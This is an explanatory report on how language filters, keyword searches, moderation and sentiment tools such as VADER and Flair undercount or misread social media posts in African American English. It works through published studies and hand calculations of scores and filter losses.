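# Does automated opinion measurement on social media misrepresent people who write in non-standard dialects?

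## How opinions are read from posts, and what a non-standard dialect is

Automated opinion measurement uses software to estimate what people think or feel from what they write online. A program collects posts, gives each one a label such as "positive" or "in favour", and adds up the labels to produce a figure for a city, an electorate or a customer base. Developers have mostly built such software from text in the standard variety of a language, the one that schools teach. The figures may misrepresent the many people who post in other varieties.

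Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, warned that sentiment analysis of social media may mischaracterise the opinions of dialect speakers or omit them. They cited Hovy and Spruit's *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016), a position paper on the ethics of software that handles human language. Hovy and Spruit argued that any collection of text carries traces of the people who wrote it, and that a model trained on it treats all language as if it came from those same people. The model then does worse or fails on text from anyone else, which can lead to what they called "exclusion" and "demographic misrepresentation". Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, wrote that opinion measurement might end up "incorrectly representing ideas and opinions from people who use non-standard language".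 These warnings were predictions, since the experiments in both Blodgett papers concern language identification and grammatical parsing, and neither paper measured opinions.

City governments now show such measurements to elected officials. *Next Level Responsiveness* (Goldsmith and Swope, 2026) describes Sugar Land, Texas, a suburb of 120,000 people where a new city council questioned a $10 million investment in transport. The city manager answered with a sentiment analysis that showed continued public support. Sugar Land's supplier, Zencity, also collects about 10 million posts, comments and other engagements a month about city operations in Los Angeles. Fort Lauderdale still uses AI sentiment tools to guide its communications, according to the Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights* (2026). In 2019, when critics dominated the public hearings on a stadium redevelopment, the city responded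 with an analysis that rated thousands of online conversations as mostly neutral or supportive. Neither case is evidence of an error, but both show how much can depend on the software's reading, which Fort Lauderdale weighed against the views of people who had turned up in person.

### From a post to a percentage

Suppose a city proposes a bus tax, and a resident writes: "The 40 bus be late every night and I ain't got no other way home. Pass that bus tax already!" A typical system would process this post in five steps.

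Analysts first collect posts, usually by matching keywords. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) lists topic classifiers and the platform's own content labels as alternatives. A keyword search for "bus tax" would find the bus post, which contains those words, but would miss a reply consisting only of "pass it already".

Next the system filters the posts it has collected. A language identification program guesses the language of each post, and the system discards any that the program does not label as English. Blodgett and O'Connor call this a crucial first step in almost any processing of web text, and say some of their own group had done it before running a sentiment analyser. They found that such filters wrongly reject tweets in African American English more often than tweets typical of white users. Other filters remove posts that give the software little to analyse. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes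 of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) started with 5.8 million tweets from Los Angeles County and kept 2.7 million after dropping those that contained links and those with five or fewer tokens (words or punctuation marks).

A scoring program then labels each remaining post. The program may be a list of words with fixed values, a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled, or a large language model following written instructions. The fourth step is to count the posts for and against the tax. The fifth is to publish the result as a percentage on a dashboard or in a briefing. The bus post is a small part of that percentage, and an official who reads it cannot tell how the program labelled this resident's post.

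### Sentiment, emotion and stance

A label's meaning depends on the task. Sentiment analysis classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. Emotion detection labels the emotions in a text. Dorn and colleagues use seven (joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and love), and a post can have several. Stance detection classifies a text as for or against a named target. The bus post is negative in sentiment and angry in emotion, but it supports the tax, so an analyst who treated sentiment as opinion would count its writer as an opponent.

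Burnham reports that social scientists widely rely on sentiment analysis to measure stance, although the two are distinct. Stance is how a person would answer a proposition, while sentiment is how positive or negative the expressed emotion is. Burnham's example is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has positive sentiment but comes from someone who opposes Trump.

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, measured how much stance and sentiment can differ. They had crowd workers label more than 4,000 tweets for stance towards one of five targets. A few months later, they showed workers the tweets without the targets and asked whether the language was positive or negative. In the training set for the target "Climate Change is a Real Concern", 49.6% of the tweets used negative language but only 3.8% were against the target, so at least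 45% were negative in tone without opposing the proposition. For atheism, 60.4% of the tweets used positive language, yet 59.3% were against the target.

The same team then calculated the best result that sentiment alone could give. They used the human sentiment labels, to rule out software errors, and chose the conversion from sentiment to stance that worked best for each target. This gave an F-score of 57.2 out of 100 (the F-score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases that are found). A fairly simple classifier trained directly on stance reached 69.0. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, built a new dataset on four topics and also found that sentiment and stance "are not highly aligned".

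None of this work is about dialect, but it matters here because sentiment is a poor guide to stance in any variety of English. If a tool records the bus post as opposition to the tax, the cause may be the dialect, or the tool may be confusing tone with position, an error it would also make with the same message in standard English. Only a difference in the tool's accuracy between the two varieties would point to dialect as the cause.

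### What a non-standard dialect is

A non-standard dialect is a rule-governed variety of a language, with grammar, sounds and vocabulary that differ from those of the standard variety used in schools and formal writing. It is called "non-standard" because of its social position. Most of the evidence on opinion measurement concerns African American English (AAE), a well-documented dialect that millions of people speak across the United States. Its speakers have close ties to particular African American communities, though some are not African American and not all African Americans speak it. Studies usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE).

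The examples below come from Blodgett and colleagues; Blodgett and O'Connor; Dorn and colleagues; and *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media* (Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015).

| Feature of AAE | Example | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing "is" or "are" | he woke | he is woke (politically aware) |
| Habitual "be" | I be out every Friday | I am usually out on Fridays |
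| "Finna", for the immediate future | my phone finna die | my phone is about to die |
| "Done", for a completed action | she done left already | she has already left |
| "Steady", for something continuous and intense | she steady complaining about him | she keeps on complaining about him |
| Negative concord | he ain't got no car | he doesn't have a car |
| Spellings that follow pronunciation | den, dat, mouf, talmbout | then, that, mouth, talking about |

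The rules affect meaning. In the invented post, "the bus be late" means that the bus is regularly late. A speaker who meant that it is late right now would say "the bus late", without a verb. SAE uses "is" for both and needs a word like "usually" to mark a habit, so a program that treats "be" as a mistake for "is" misses that the lateness is habitual. The two negatives in "ain't got no other way home" express a single negation, as they do in Spanish.

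Dialect spelling also has a pattern. "Den", "dat" and "dis" all replace an initial "th" with "d". A typo such as "teh" follows no such rule and doesn't reflect anyone's pronunciation. Internet slang is also distinct from dialect, though both can appear in the same post. Blodgett and O'Connor quote the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", in which "den" and "finna" are AAE and "af" (an intensifier, short for "as fuck") is internet-specific.

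In practice, dialect and slang are hard to separate. Blodgett and colleagues found abbreviations such as "kmsl" and respellings such as "axx" that don't reflect any pronunciation and don't appear in earlier descriptions of AAE, but were highly specific to AAE-speaking communities online. Unusual spelling is not limited to AAE, however. The researchers listed words strongly associated with African American neighbourhoods and words strongly associated with white ones, then checked both lists against a dictionary of about 628,000 words. The dictionary lacked 79.1% of the first list and 58.2% of the second. Software that handles informal spelling badly will therefore have trouble with everyone on social media, but more with some groups than others.

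### How researchers find dialect posts

Posts are not labeled by dialect, and researchers cannot ask millions of authors how they speak, so they have to infer dialect from other evidence. Two methods of doing this matter most for what follows.

Blodgett and colleagues took the tweets with coordinates inside the United States from an archive of 16 billion sent in 2013. They matched each to its census blockgroup, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people whose racial make-up the Census Bureau publishes. They removed retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers to keep casual conversation, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they then calculated the average shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user had tweeted from.

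A statistical model then learns four vocabularies, one for each group. It assigns every word in every tweet to one of the four and repeats the assignment several hundred times, until the results settle. On each pass, the weight for assigning a word to group *k* is

weight(*k*) = (how typical the word is of *k*'s vocabulary) × (*n<sub>k</sub>* + 10*c<sub>k</sub>*) / (*n* + 10)

where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n<sub>k</sub>* is how many of them currently belong to *k*, and *c<sub>k</sub>* is the census share of group *k* for that user. A word such as "talmbout" drifts into the African American vocabulary because people in Black neighbourhoods type it, and once there it pulls the rest of its tweet the same way. By the end, "talmbout" was about 810 times as probable in that vocabulary as in the others.

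A tweet's score is the share of its words that belong to the African American vocabulary. In 2016 the team kept all tweets by users who scored at least 80%, which gave 830,000 tweets. Blodgett and O'Connor instead kept individual tweets that scored above 80%, which they called "AA-aligned", and compared them with a matching "white-aligned" set. Habitual "be" was about twelve times as frequent in the 2016 African American corpus as in the white one, which supports the method.

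The method can go wrong because the researchers chose the number 10 in the formula, which gives the neighbourhood as much weight as ten words of text, and the average tweet in their samples had only 9.4 tokens. If somebody whose neighbourhoods are 90% Black writes a ten-word tweet, the second factor for one word is 9/19, or 0.47, even if none of the other nine belongs to the African American vocabulary. A tweet can thus score high partly because of where its author lives, and an AAE speaker in a mostly white suburb can score low. Blodgett and O'Connor acknowledge this and hesitate to call the two sets "AAE" and "SAE", since strictly they come from "demographically correlated language models". A higher score also does not reliably mean denser dialect. The AAE constructions that the 2016 team counted were most common in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 and rarer above that, perhaps because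 the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

The other method, dialect density, uses only the text. Dorn and colleagues search each tweet for fifteen features, including habitual "be", missing "is" and "steady", score each one from 0 to 1, and average the scores. They count a tweet as high-density if its average is 0.07 or more. A short post has room for few features, and a tweet with one feature at full strength and none of the others scores 1/15, or about 0.067. A high-density tweet may therefore contain little more than one clear feature. Average density was higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.68), which is some evidence that the score tracks the dialect.

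The score has different weaknesses from the census method. It covers only features that linguists have studied, and some of the grammar tools that detect them work badly on AAE. Two of the fifteen features involve profanity or a slur, so a high score can partly reflect swearing. That matters for any study of anger, including this one, which found that emotion models wrongly detect anger in AAE more than twice as often as in other tweets. People quoting or mocking the dialect can also use its features. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated that they accounted for about one in twenty uses of "bafroom" on Twitter.

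Both methods are proxies for language, and neither identifies anyone's race. If software misreads AA-aligned or high-density posts, that finding applies to anyone who writes in AAE, whatever their background, but not to African Americans who write in SAE.

### Omitted, misread, and miscounted

The 2016 warning covered two failures. A system may omit a post, so its author's opinion never gets a label, or it may misread a post that it keeps. These failures can make the published total wrong, which is what a city council or a reader of polls would care about.

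These need not occur together. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts about the bus tax, 800 are in SAE and split evenly, and 200 are in AAE, with 150 in favour. True support is 55%. If a language filter discards half of the AAE posts at random, measured support drops to 52.8%. If the filter works but the scoring program misreads 60 of the 150 AAE supporters as opponents, measured support falls to 49%, short of a majority. If the program instead misreads 40 AAE supporters as opponents and 40 AAE opponents as supporters, the errors cancel and measured support stays at 55%, even though two in five AAE posts were misread. The accuracy of the total therefore has to be checked separately from whether the software reads everyone equally well.

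The remedies differ as well. The Florida League of Cities advises cities to check for "demographic blind spots", meaning neighbourhoods or groups that are not being heard, and to reach out to them. Outreach may help with people who are missing from the data, but it doesn't help residents whose posts were collected but mislabelled.

A fourth problem is who uses the platform. Twitter users are not a representative sample of the population, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, and even perfect software would not change that. Survey researchers can partly correct this kind of imbalance by weighting responses. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, for example, runs a standing panel of about a tenth of its 60,000 residents, and Goldsmith and Swope note that the results can be weighted to match the city by age, gender, race and neighbourhood. Weighting corrects for who answered, but it doesn't fix answers that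 were scored wrongly. African Americans made up a larger share of Twitter's early users than of the country's population, according to Blodgett and O'Connor, so a study of those years could collect many posts in AAE and still misread them.

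## Posts discarded before any opinion is read

A post in AAE may never reach the program that scores opinion. A keyword search may not find it, a language filter may reject it as non-English, or the platform may already have removed it as abusive. Researchers have measured the losses from language filters most carefully.

### How a program decides that a post is English

A language identification program usually works with short runs of characters. It breaks "phone" into runs such as "pho", "hon" and "one", and compares them with the runs typical of each language it covers. Developers take the typical frequencies from sample texts. For langid.py, a popular free program that covers 97 languages, the samples included Wikipedia, Reuters news and European legislation, according to Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2017), in *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English*. The program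 gives each language *L* a score:

score(*L*) = P(*L*) × P(*s*<sub>1</sub> | *L*) × P(*s*<sub>2</sub> | *L*) × …

P(*L*) is the probability of the language before the program processes the text, and P(*s* | *L*) is how frequent the run *s* is in that language's samples. The program picks the language with the highest score.

AAE spellings produce runs of letters that are rare in encyclopedias and legislation. The ordinary English words in a long post outweigh this effect, but one or two respellings can decide the result in a post of five words.

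The multiplication also makes the program overconfident, because it treats overlapping runs as independent evidence. Suppose a post contains 20 runs that are each 1.5 times as frequent in Danish as in English. The Danish score is then about 3,300 times the English one, and the program reports more than 99.9% confidence. Blodgett and O'Connor found two English tweets that langid.py labelled as Danish with that much confidence. One was "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" The other begins "he woke af smart af educated af" and uses "af" seven times. "Af" and "den" are very common words in Danish, which probably explains why the program chose that language. But "af" is also internet slang, so dialect was not the only cause of the errors, and slang was probably the main cause in the second tweet.

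### The 2017 test

Blodgett and colleagues (2016) found that the language identifier langid.py rejected 13.2% of the tweets in their African American corpus as non-English, compared with 7.6% in their white corpus. They read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. But short tweets are hard to identify in any dialect, and the tweets with the highest African American scores were shorter than average, so length alone might have produced the gap.

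Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length. They sorted tweets into four bands by number of words and drew 2,500 AA-aligned and 2,500 white-aligned tweets from each, 20,000 in all. In May 2017 they ran these through langid.py and two commercial services, IBM Watson and Microsoft Azure. Google's service returned an error for every message. They also used the language labels that Twitter's identifier had attached to the tweets in 2013. After reading hundreds of the tweets, they concluded that nearly all were English, so they could treat the share labelled English as each program's accuracy.

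| Share labelled English, AA-aligned / white-aligned (%) | 5 words or fewer | 6 to 10 | 11 to 15 | More than 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 / 70.8 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.2 / 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 / 77.9 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 / 94.2 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 / 73.7 | 87.5 / 91.5 | 95.7 / 96.0 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

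White-aligned tweets passed the filter more often in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The gap was widest for the shortest tweets under Twitter's own identifier, where 54.0% of AA-aligned tweets and 73.7% of white-aligned ones passed. At those rates, opinions in AA-aligned tweets would be underrepresented by 27% relative to those in white-aligned tweets.

That 27% is the worst case. The same calculation for tweets of five words or fewer gives 19% for IBM Watson, 7% for Microsoft Azure and 4% for langid.py. For longer tweets, no gap exceeds seven points, Azure's gaps are about one point or less, and Twitter's gap reverses in the longest length band. Blogs and long comments would probably lose little at this step.

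However, 41.7% of AA-aligned tweets in the full corpus had five words or fewer. If Twitter's identifier rejected 46% of those, it would have removed about 19% of all AA-aligned tweets through short posts alone. It also rejected some white-aligned tweets, so the relative shortfall over all lengths is smaller than 27%. In the 2016 corpora, which mix lengths, Twitter's identifier accepted 75.6% of the African American tweets and 82.4% of the white ones, counting a missing label as a rejection. The relative shortfall there is about 8%, which would change a published total only if the missing posts differed in opinion, on balance, from the rest.

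An analyst could avoid the problem by dropping every post of five words or fewer, as Dorn and colleagues did in their Los Angeles study. The rule is the same for everyone, but it would discard those 41.7%. It would probably also remove more AAE than SAE, since tweets with high African American scores tend to be shorter.

### Two repairs, and what they recovered

Blodgett and colleagues had already proposed a fix in 2016. Their ensemble first runs langid.py and accepts any tweet labelled as English. If langid.py gives another label, the ensemble checks the tweet against the four vocabularies that the team had learned from neighbourhood data. It still accepts the tweet as English if at least 90% of it appears to come from the African American, Hispanic and white vocabularies combined. Among tweets from 2014 with African American scores above 80%, the share accepted as English rose from 80.1%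 to 99.5%. Among those with white scores above 80%, it rose from 96.8% to 99.9%, so the gap almost disappeared.

That test favoured the ensemble, because the same vocabulary model selected the tweets and overrode langid.py. A 2017 study by Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor was fairer. They labelled 10,502 randomly chosen tweets by hand and removed ambiguous and machine-generated ones. Among English tweets of five words or fewer, langid.py recognised 80.7% and the ensemble 91.9%. The study does not split these results by dialect, so they do not show how much of the gain was in AAE tweets. Retraining langid.py on labelled tweets worked about as well as the ensemble. Across all lengths, the original program recognised 88.6% of English tweets, the ensemble 93.0%, the retrained program 94.0%, and the two methods combined 95.7%.

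*Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* (Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2017) describes a new identifier, EquiLID, built from more varied text. The team collected 97.8 million tweets by people in 197 countries who appeared to write in only one language. If at least 95% of a person's tweets had the same language label, the team assumed that the rest were in that language. Existing programs had labelled about nine million of the tweets differently, nearly always wrongly, and the team used such tweets as training examples. They also added text from slang websites and the AAE tweets from 2016.

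EquiLID's developers tested it on 984,000 tweets, nearly all in English, that contained health-related words and came from cities in 25 countries with English-speaking populations. In the least developed countries, EquiLID recovered 30% more of these tweets than the older programs did, with gains of 23.9% for Nigeria and 17.4% for India. The older programs were therefore losing other varieties of English too, including Nigerian tweets with phrases like "nyt gan u dey tweet". The study gives no separate result for AAE.

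### Identifiers and filters in use now

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 comparison on current identifiers. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) states that identifiers do worse on non-standard English, but cites only a 2017 paper from Blodgett's group as evidence. Older software also remains in use. The same team used langid.py to remove stray English lines from their new test set of 109 languages, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin and four other languages because langid.py wrongly labelled too many lines in those languages as English.

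Many newer programs use fastText, a fast text classifier that *OpenLID-v3* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for large collections. It converts whole words and runs of characters into lists of numbers, adds the lists together and classifies the sum. Like langid.py, it depends on its training text.

Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, tested eight language identifiers that they considered representative of current practice. These did not include the ensemble or EquiLID, and the researchers left out large language models as too demanding for quick, routine filtering. All eight programs did worse on tweets than on professionally translated sentences, counting only the languages each program supports. GlotLID, a fastText program that covers more than 2,000 languages, fell from an F-score of 95.7 to 71.8, and langid.py fell from 91.4 to 77.4. Informal text is still hard for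 these programs, but the tweets are not sorted by dialect, and some of the errors probably come from confusing similar languages such as Portuguese and Galician.

Current language identifiers can still recognize English with some unusual spellings. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) replaced letters in English sentences with other characters, as in "n00b", and four identifiers still had F-scores between 72 and 98. When they put a space between every letter, the best score was 12. Software made both changes, and the sentences averaged more than eleven words, so short posts with real dialect spellings remain untested.

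The nearest current evidence on AAE concerns the filters that developers use to choose web pages for training language models. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of these filters on documents that the 2016 vocabulary model scored as at least 80% African American or at least 80% white. Thirteen filters, including a fastText language identifier and a fastText toxicity filter, gave the African American documents lower scores than the white documents. The paper reports standardised averages, which show the direction of the difference but not how many documents a filter would reject.

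The documents are also much longer than tweets, and the vocabulary model is less reliable on web pages. In another web collection, AAE speakers read documents that the model had scored at 80% or more for AAE, and found features of AAE in fewer than a third of them. Many were lists of search terms or artists' names. Some filters may therefore have given low scores to junk text as well as dialect.

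English from outside the main English-speaking countries can also be filtered out. *AboutMe* (2024) found that most English filters favour web pages from North America, northern Europe, Australia and New Zealand. One reason is that language identifiers can mislabel English text that contains foreign names. Losses can be far greater for languages with less training text. In a small test in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), an older fastText identifier recognised 3 of 40 Somali texts, while GlotLID recognised 29.

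### Dialect spellings that a keyword search misses

A keyword search matches strings of letters, so a search for "something" misses "sumn", and a search for "talking about" misses "talmbout". The analyst never sees the missed posts, so they can't check them the way they could check posts that a language filter rejected.

The size of the loss depends on the topic. The names of politicians and bills have fairly fixed spellings, so searches for them are less likely to miss posts than searches for everyday words. The health study by Jurgens and colleagues started from a list of 385 words, so a tweet that used only spellings outside the list was never counted, however good the identifier was. The dictionary check by Blodgett and colleagues suggests that posts in AAE are more likely to be missed, since more of its typical words have spellings that the dictionary doesn't list. But that check counted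 words in a vocabulary, most of which would never be search terms, so it cannot show how many posts a real search would miss.

Analysts can add dialect spellings to their lists. When Blodgett and colleagues searched for AAE grammar, they ranked words by how strongly each was associated with the African American vocabulary, read through the ranking, and added "b" as a spelling of "be" and "gne" as a spelling of "gone". The added spellings, especially short ones like "b", can bring in irrelevant posts.

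### Posts that moderation removes

Platforms use software to detect abusive posts, which they may hide or delete. If the software wrongly scores posts in AAE as toxic, they can disappear before an analyst collects them. Two 2019 studies, one by Davidson and colleagues and the other by Sap and colleagues, found that hate speech classifiers were more likely to flag tweets in AAE, a result that prompted much of the later research.

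Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, looked for the cause. They trained two classifiers on existing hate speech datasets and applied them to tweets with African American scores of at least 90%. When they replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning in about 6,000 of these tweets, the share that the classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. Four types of AAE grammar made little difference. Vocabulary therefore seems to matter more than grammar, although swearing doesn't account for most of the flags. In one of the datasets, "offensive" covers any text with profanity, so a classifier that flags friendly swearing is applying the label as defined, but the label shouldn't be treated as a reason to delete the post.

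Simple lists of banned words can remove AAE disproportionately. Deas and colleagues counted documents in C4, a web collection used to train language models, with and without its list of banned terms. They found that the list removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those classed as AAE (from 447,032 to 280,604). The vocabulary model's errors on web pages affect this comparison too. An analyst who drops posts containing profanity applies much the same filter.

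*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five widely used commercial moderation services, found that they also tended to flag too much text in dialect and too many slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Platforms are now replacing older classifiers with large language models that follow a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems, four of them built for moderation, and Perspective API, an older classifier that is being retired. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. No system's results reliably matched those judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

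Reclaimed slurs are a small part of AAE, and many posts in the dialect contain none. These studies also don't count the posts that platforms deleted, so they don't show how large this loss is. As a simple fix, Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, but this changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

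## How word lists and trained classifiers score dialect

After collection and filtering, a program scores each remaining post. Before large language models, this program usually relied on a word list or a trained classifier, and dialect causes different errors in each. A word list gives no score to words missing from it and the wrong score to some others. A classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of negative feeling.

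### Scoring a sentence by hand

VADER is a free word-list tool for scoring sentiment in social media posts. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), then kept about 7,500. "Okay" has a score of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

A widely used version comes with NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language. Hutto, Klein and colleagues publish its rules in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. In simplified form, the program works like this:

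1. It looks up each word. A word with no entry counts as zero.
2. It checks the three words before each scored word. An intensifier such as "really" moves the score up to 0.293 further from zero, and each negation multiplies it by −0.74. A scored word in capitals gets an extra 0.733 if the rest of the text is not in capitals.
3. If the text contains "but", it halves the scores before that word and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
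4. It adds up the scores and moves the total 0.292 further from zero for each exclamation mark, up to four.
5. It converts the total *s* to a final score between −1 and 1 with the formula *s* / √(*s*² + 15).

By convention, a final score of 0.05 or more is positive, −0.05 or less is negative, and anything in between is neutral.

Suppose a resident complains in SAE: "That bus has never been good." Only "good" is in the word list, with a score of 1.9. Because "never" is within three words of "good", that score is multiplied by −0.74, giving −1.41. The final score is −1.41 / √(1.98 + 15) = −0.34, which is correctly negative.

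In AAE the same complaint could be "That bus ain't never been good." VADER's list of negations includes both "ain't" and "never", and both are close enough to "good" to affect its score, so the program multiplies that score by −0.74 twice. "Good" ends up at +1.04 and the sentence at +0.26, so VADER labels the complaint as positive.

### Four ways to misread a post

The double negation in that example expresses a single negation, but VADER's rule treats the second negative as cancelling the first. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* tests multiple negation as one of its two features, partly because it is so common. The error doesn't affect every double negative. VADER's list of negations doesn't include "no", so the program reverses "good" only once in "ain't no good".

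Respelling causes a different error. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) describes spellings such as "tha" (the), "ova" (over) and "iont" (I don't) as very common in AAE tweets. VADER's list of negations doesn't include "iont" or "neva" (never), so the program misses the negation. The table applies the rules to four versions of the complaint.

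| Sentence | Adjusted score of "good" | Final score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| That bus has never been good | −1.41 | −0.34 | negative |
| That bus ain't never been good | +1.04 | +0.26 | positive |
| That bus neva been good | +1.90 | +0.44 | positive |
| That bus ain't neva been good | −1.41 | −0.34 | negative |

The last label is right only because two errors cancel out. VADER doesn't recognise "neva", so it applies a single reversal, for "ain't". When the word that expresses the feeling is missing from VADER's list, the score is usually neutral. Some respellings do have entries, such as "sux", which has the same −1.5 score as "sucks".

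A word can also have the opposite polarity in the dialect. The linguist Sonja Lanehart gave "bad meaning good" as an example in MPR News' *A new dictionary will document the lexicon of African American English* (2022). Apache's copy of AFINN, another word list, scores "bad" as −3 whatever the writer means. VADER makes exceptions for a few phrases, including "the bomb" and "the shit", which it scores as +3. But the code checks for these only when at least three words come before the scored word. "That show was the shit" therefore gets the positive score, while "It's the shit" and any post that spells the phrase "tha shit" get the score of the swear word alone.

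Finally, a swear word can express emphasis or affection, which a fixed score can't reflect. AFINN gives "bitch" −5, the lowest score on its scale, so one friendly use cancels or outweighs any single positive word in the post. VADER handles "fucking" better, treating it as an intensifier like "very". Many people who don't write in AAE also swear for emphasis or use double negatives, and the tools mis-score their posts in the same way.

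The rating process helps explain why dialect meanings are missing. Hutto and Gilbert accepted only raters who scored at least 80% on a college-level reading test, and asked them to choose the score that "most other people" would choose. Suppose nine raters give "bad" −3 and one, who has the AAE meaning in mind, gives it +3. The average is −2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.8. Hutto and Gilbert dropped words for disagreement only when the standard deviation reached 2.5, so "bad" enters the list as clearly negative. The instruction to choose the majority's answer would also discourage the one rater from giving +3.

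### What a trained classifier learns

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which words go with which label. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of positive and negative posts, and "finna" appears in 30 negative posts and 10 positive ones. A simple classifier would then treat "finna" as 3-to-1 evidence for a negative label. If nothing else in "I'm finna eat" pointed either way, the classifier would rate the post 75% likely to be negative, although "finna" only means "about to". A word list usually wouldn't include "finna", so it would ignore the word.

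The imbalance might arise because labellers misread posts in AAE, or because the AAE posts in the training set happened to be complaints. The classifier cannot distinguish these causes. In *Language, Identity, and Bias*, a thesis on hate speech detection, Dees (2025) also concludes that the make-up of the training data shapes what a classifier detects.

Classifiers attach sentiment to words that express none. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 competition entries on sentences that differed only in the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "Amanda". Most of the systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences mentioning one race or one gender, though the differences were small. All the sentences were in standard English, so the study did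 not test how the systems score dialect.

Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) compared African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) directly in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. They took 2,019 tweets with very high African American scores and paid crowd workers to translate them into SAE. They scored the last five words of each version with DistilBERT, a small language model that had learned sentiment from film reviews. It labelled 57.7% of the AAE endings and 49.9% of the SAE endings as negative. AAE speakers checked 156 pairs and judged that 90% had the same meaning, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The test doesn't show whether DistilBERT had learned to associate the dialect with negative reviews or was guessing at unfamiliar words. The model also has no neutral option, so it labelled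 even endings that expressed no feeling as positive or negative.

### The widest comparison of the older tools

Resende and colleagues tested three sentiment tools and three toxicity tools. Of the sentiment tools, VADER and TextBlob use word lists, while Flair is a trained classifier. The toxicity tools (Perspective, Detoxify and a version of Detoxify meant to be less biased) are all trained classifiers. They ran the tools on 500 tweets (half in AAE), the subtitles of 634 YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with 142 African American and 39 white speakers from Ohio. To measure dialect, they counted expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE with more than 1,800 entries.

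On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Flair scored "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" at +0.98. It scored a version with "neva", "ina house" and a reclaimed form of the n-word in place of "friends" at −0.73. The slur probably caused most of that drop, because respelling alone had little effect in another pair, where Flair scored "I can't forget you" at +1.00 and "Cant fuhgit you" at +0.91. Detoxify was much more sensitive to that respelling, which raised its toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.76.

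The differences were less dramatic across the full datasets, where the researchers compared the scores of texts with and without AAE expressions. VADER and TextBlob showed a mild bias, mainly among low scores. Flair gave lower scores to texts with AAE expressions in the YouTube reviews and interviews, but showed no significant difference on tweets with at least one expression, the study's only nonsignificant comparison. The toxicity tools gave much higher scores to tweets with AAE expressions.

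A raw difference could reflect topic or sentence structure, so the researchers fitted regressions that controlled for parts of speech and word categories such as swearing, negation and internet slang. The table gives the remaining effect of AAE expressions, with "none" where it was not statistically significant.

| Tool | Tweets | YouTube reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (word list) | 0.09 | 0.06 | none |
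| TextBlob (word list) | none | none | none |
| Flair (trained) | none | none | −0.94 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Detoxify (toxicity) | 0.18 | none | 0.18 |
| Detoxify Unbiased (toxicity) | none | 0.13 | 0.21 |

A positive number means a more negative or more toxic score, except for Flair, where a negative number means more negative sentiment. Each number compares a text with the most AAE expressions in its dataset to one with none. In a standard logistic model, an effect of 0.09 would raise a VADER negative score of 0.10 to about 0.11. Flair's far larger effect in the interviews would move a neutral text about halfway to the negative end of the scale. But none of the sentiment tools showed a large effect on tweets, which are the closest of the three datasets to the posts that opinion tools process.

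Swearing did not explain the results. The team repeated its experiments without any text that contained one of 363 swear words and found no significant change. However, Dorn and colleagues found that emotion models' predictions of anger were closely tied to profanity in African American English (AAE).

The researchers also looked for pairs of texts with similar meanings but very different scores. Among 568 such pairs from YouTube, the text with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 48% and fewer in 37%. Among 243 pairs from the interviews, the figures were 77% and 12%. These results combine all six tools, so they can't show how much of the pattern comes from sentiment analysis. Only about one in a thousand YouTube pairs with very different scores had similar meanings, and the researchers found no such pairs among the tweets.

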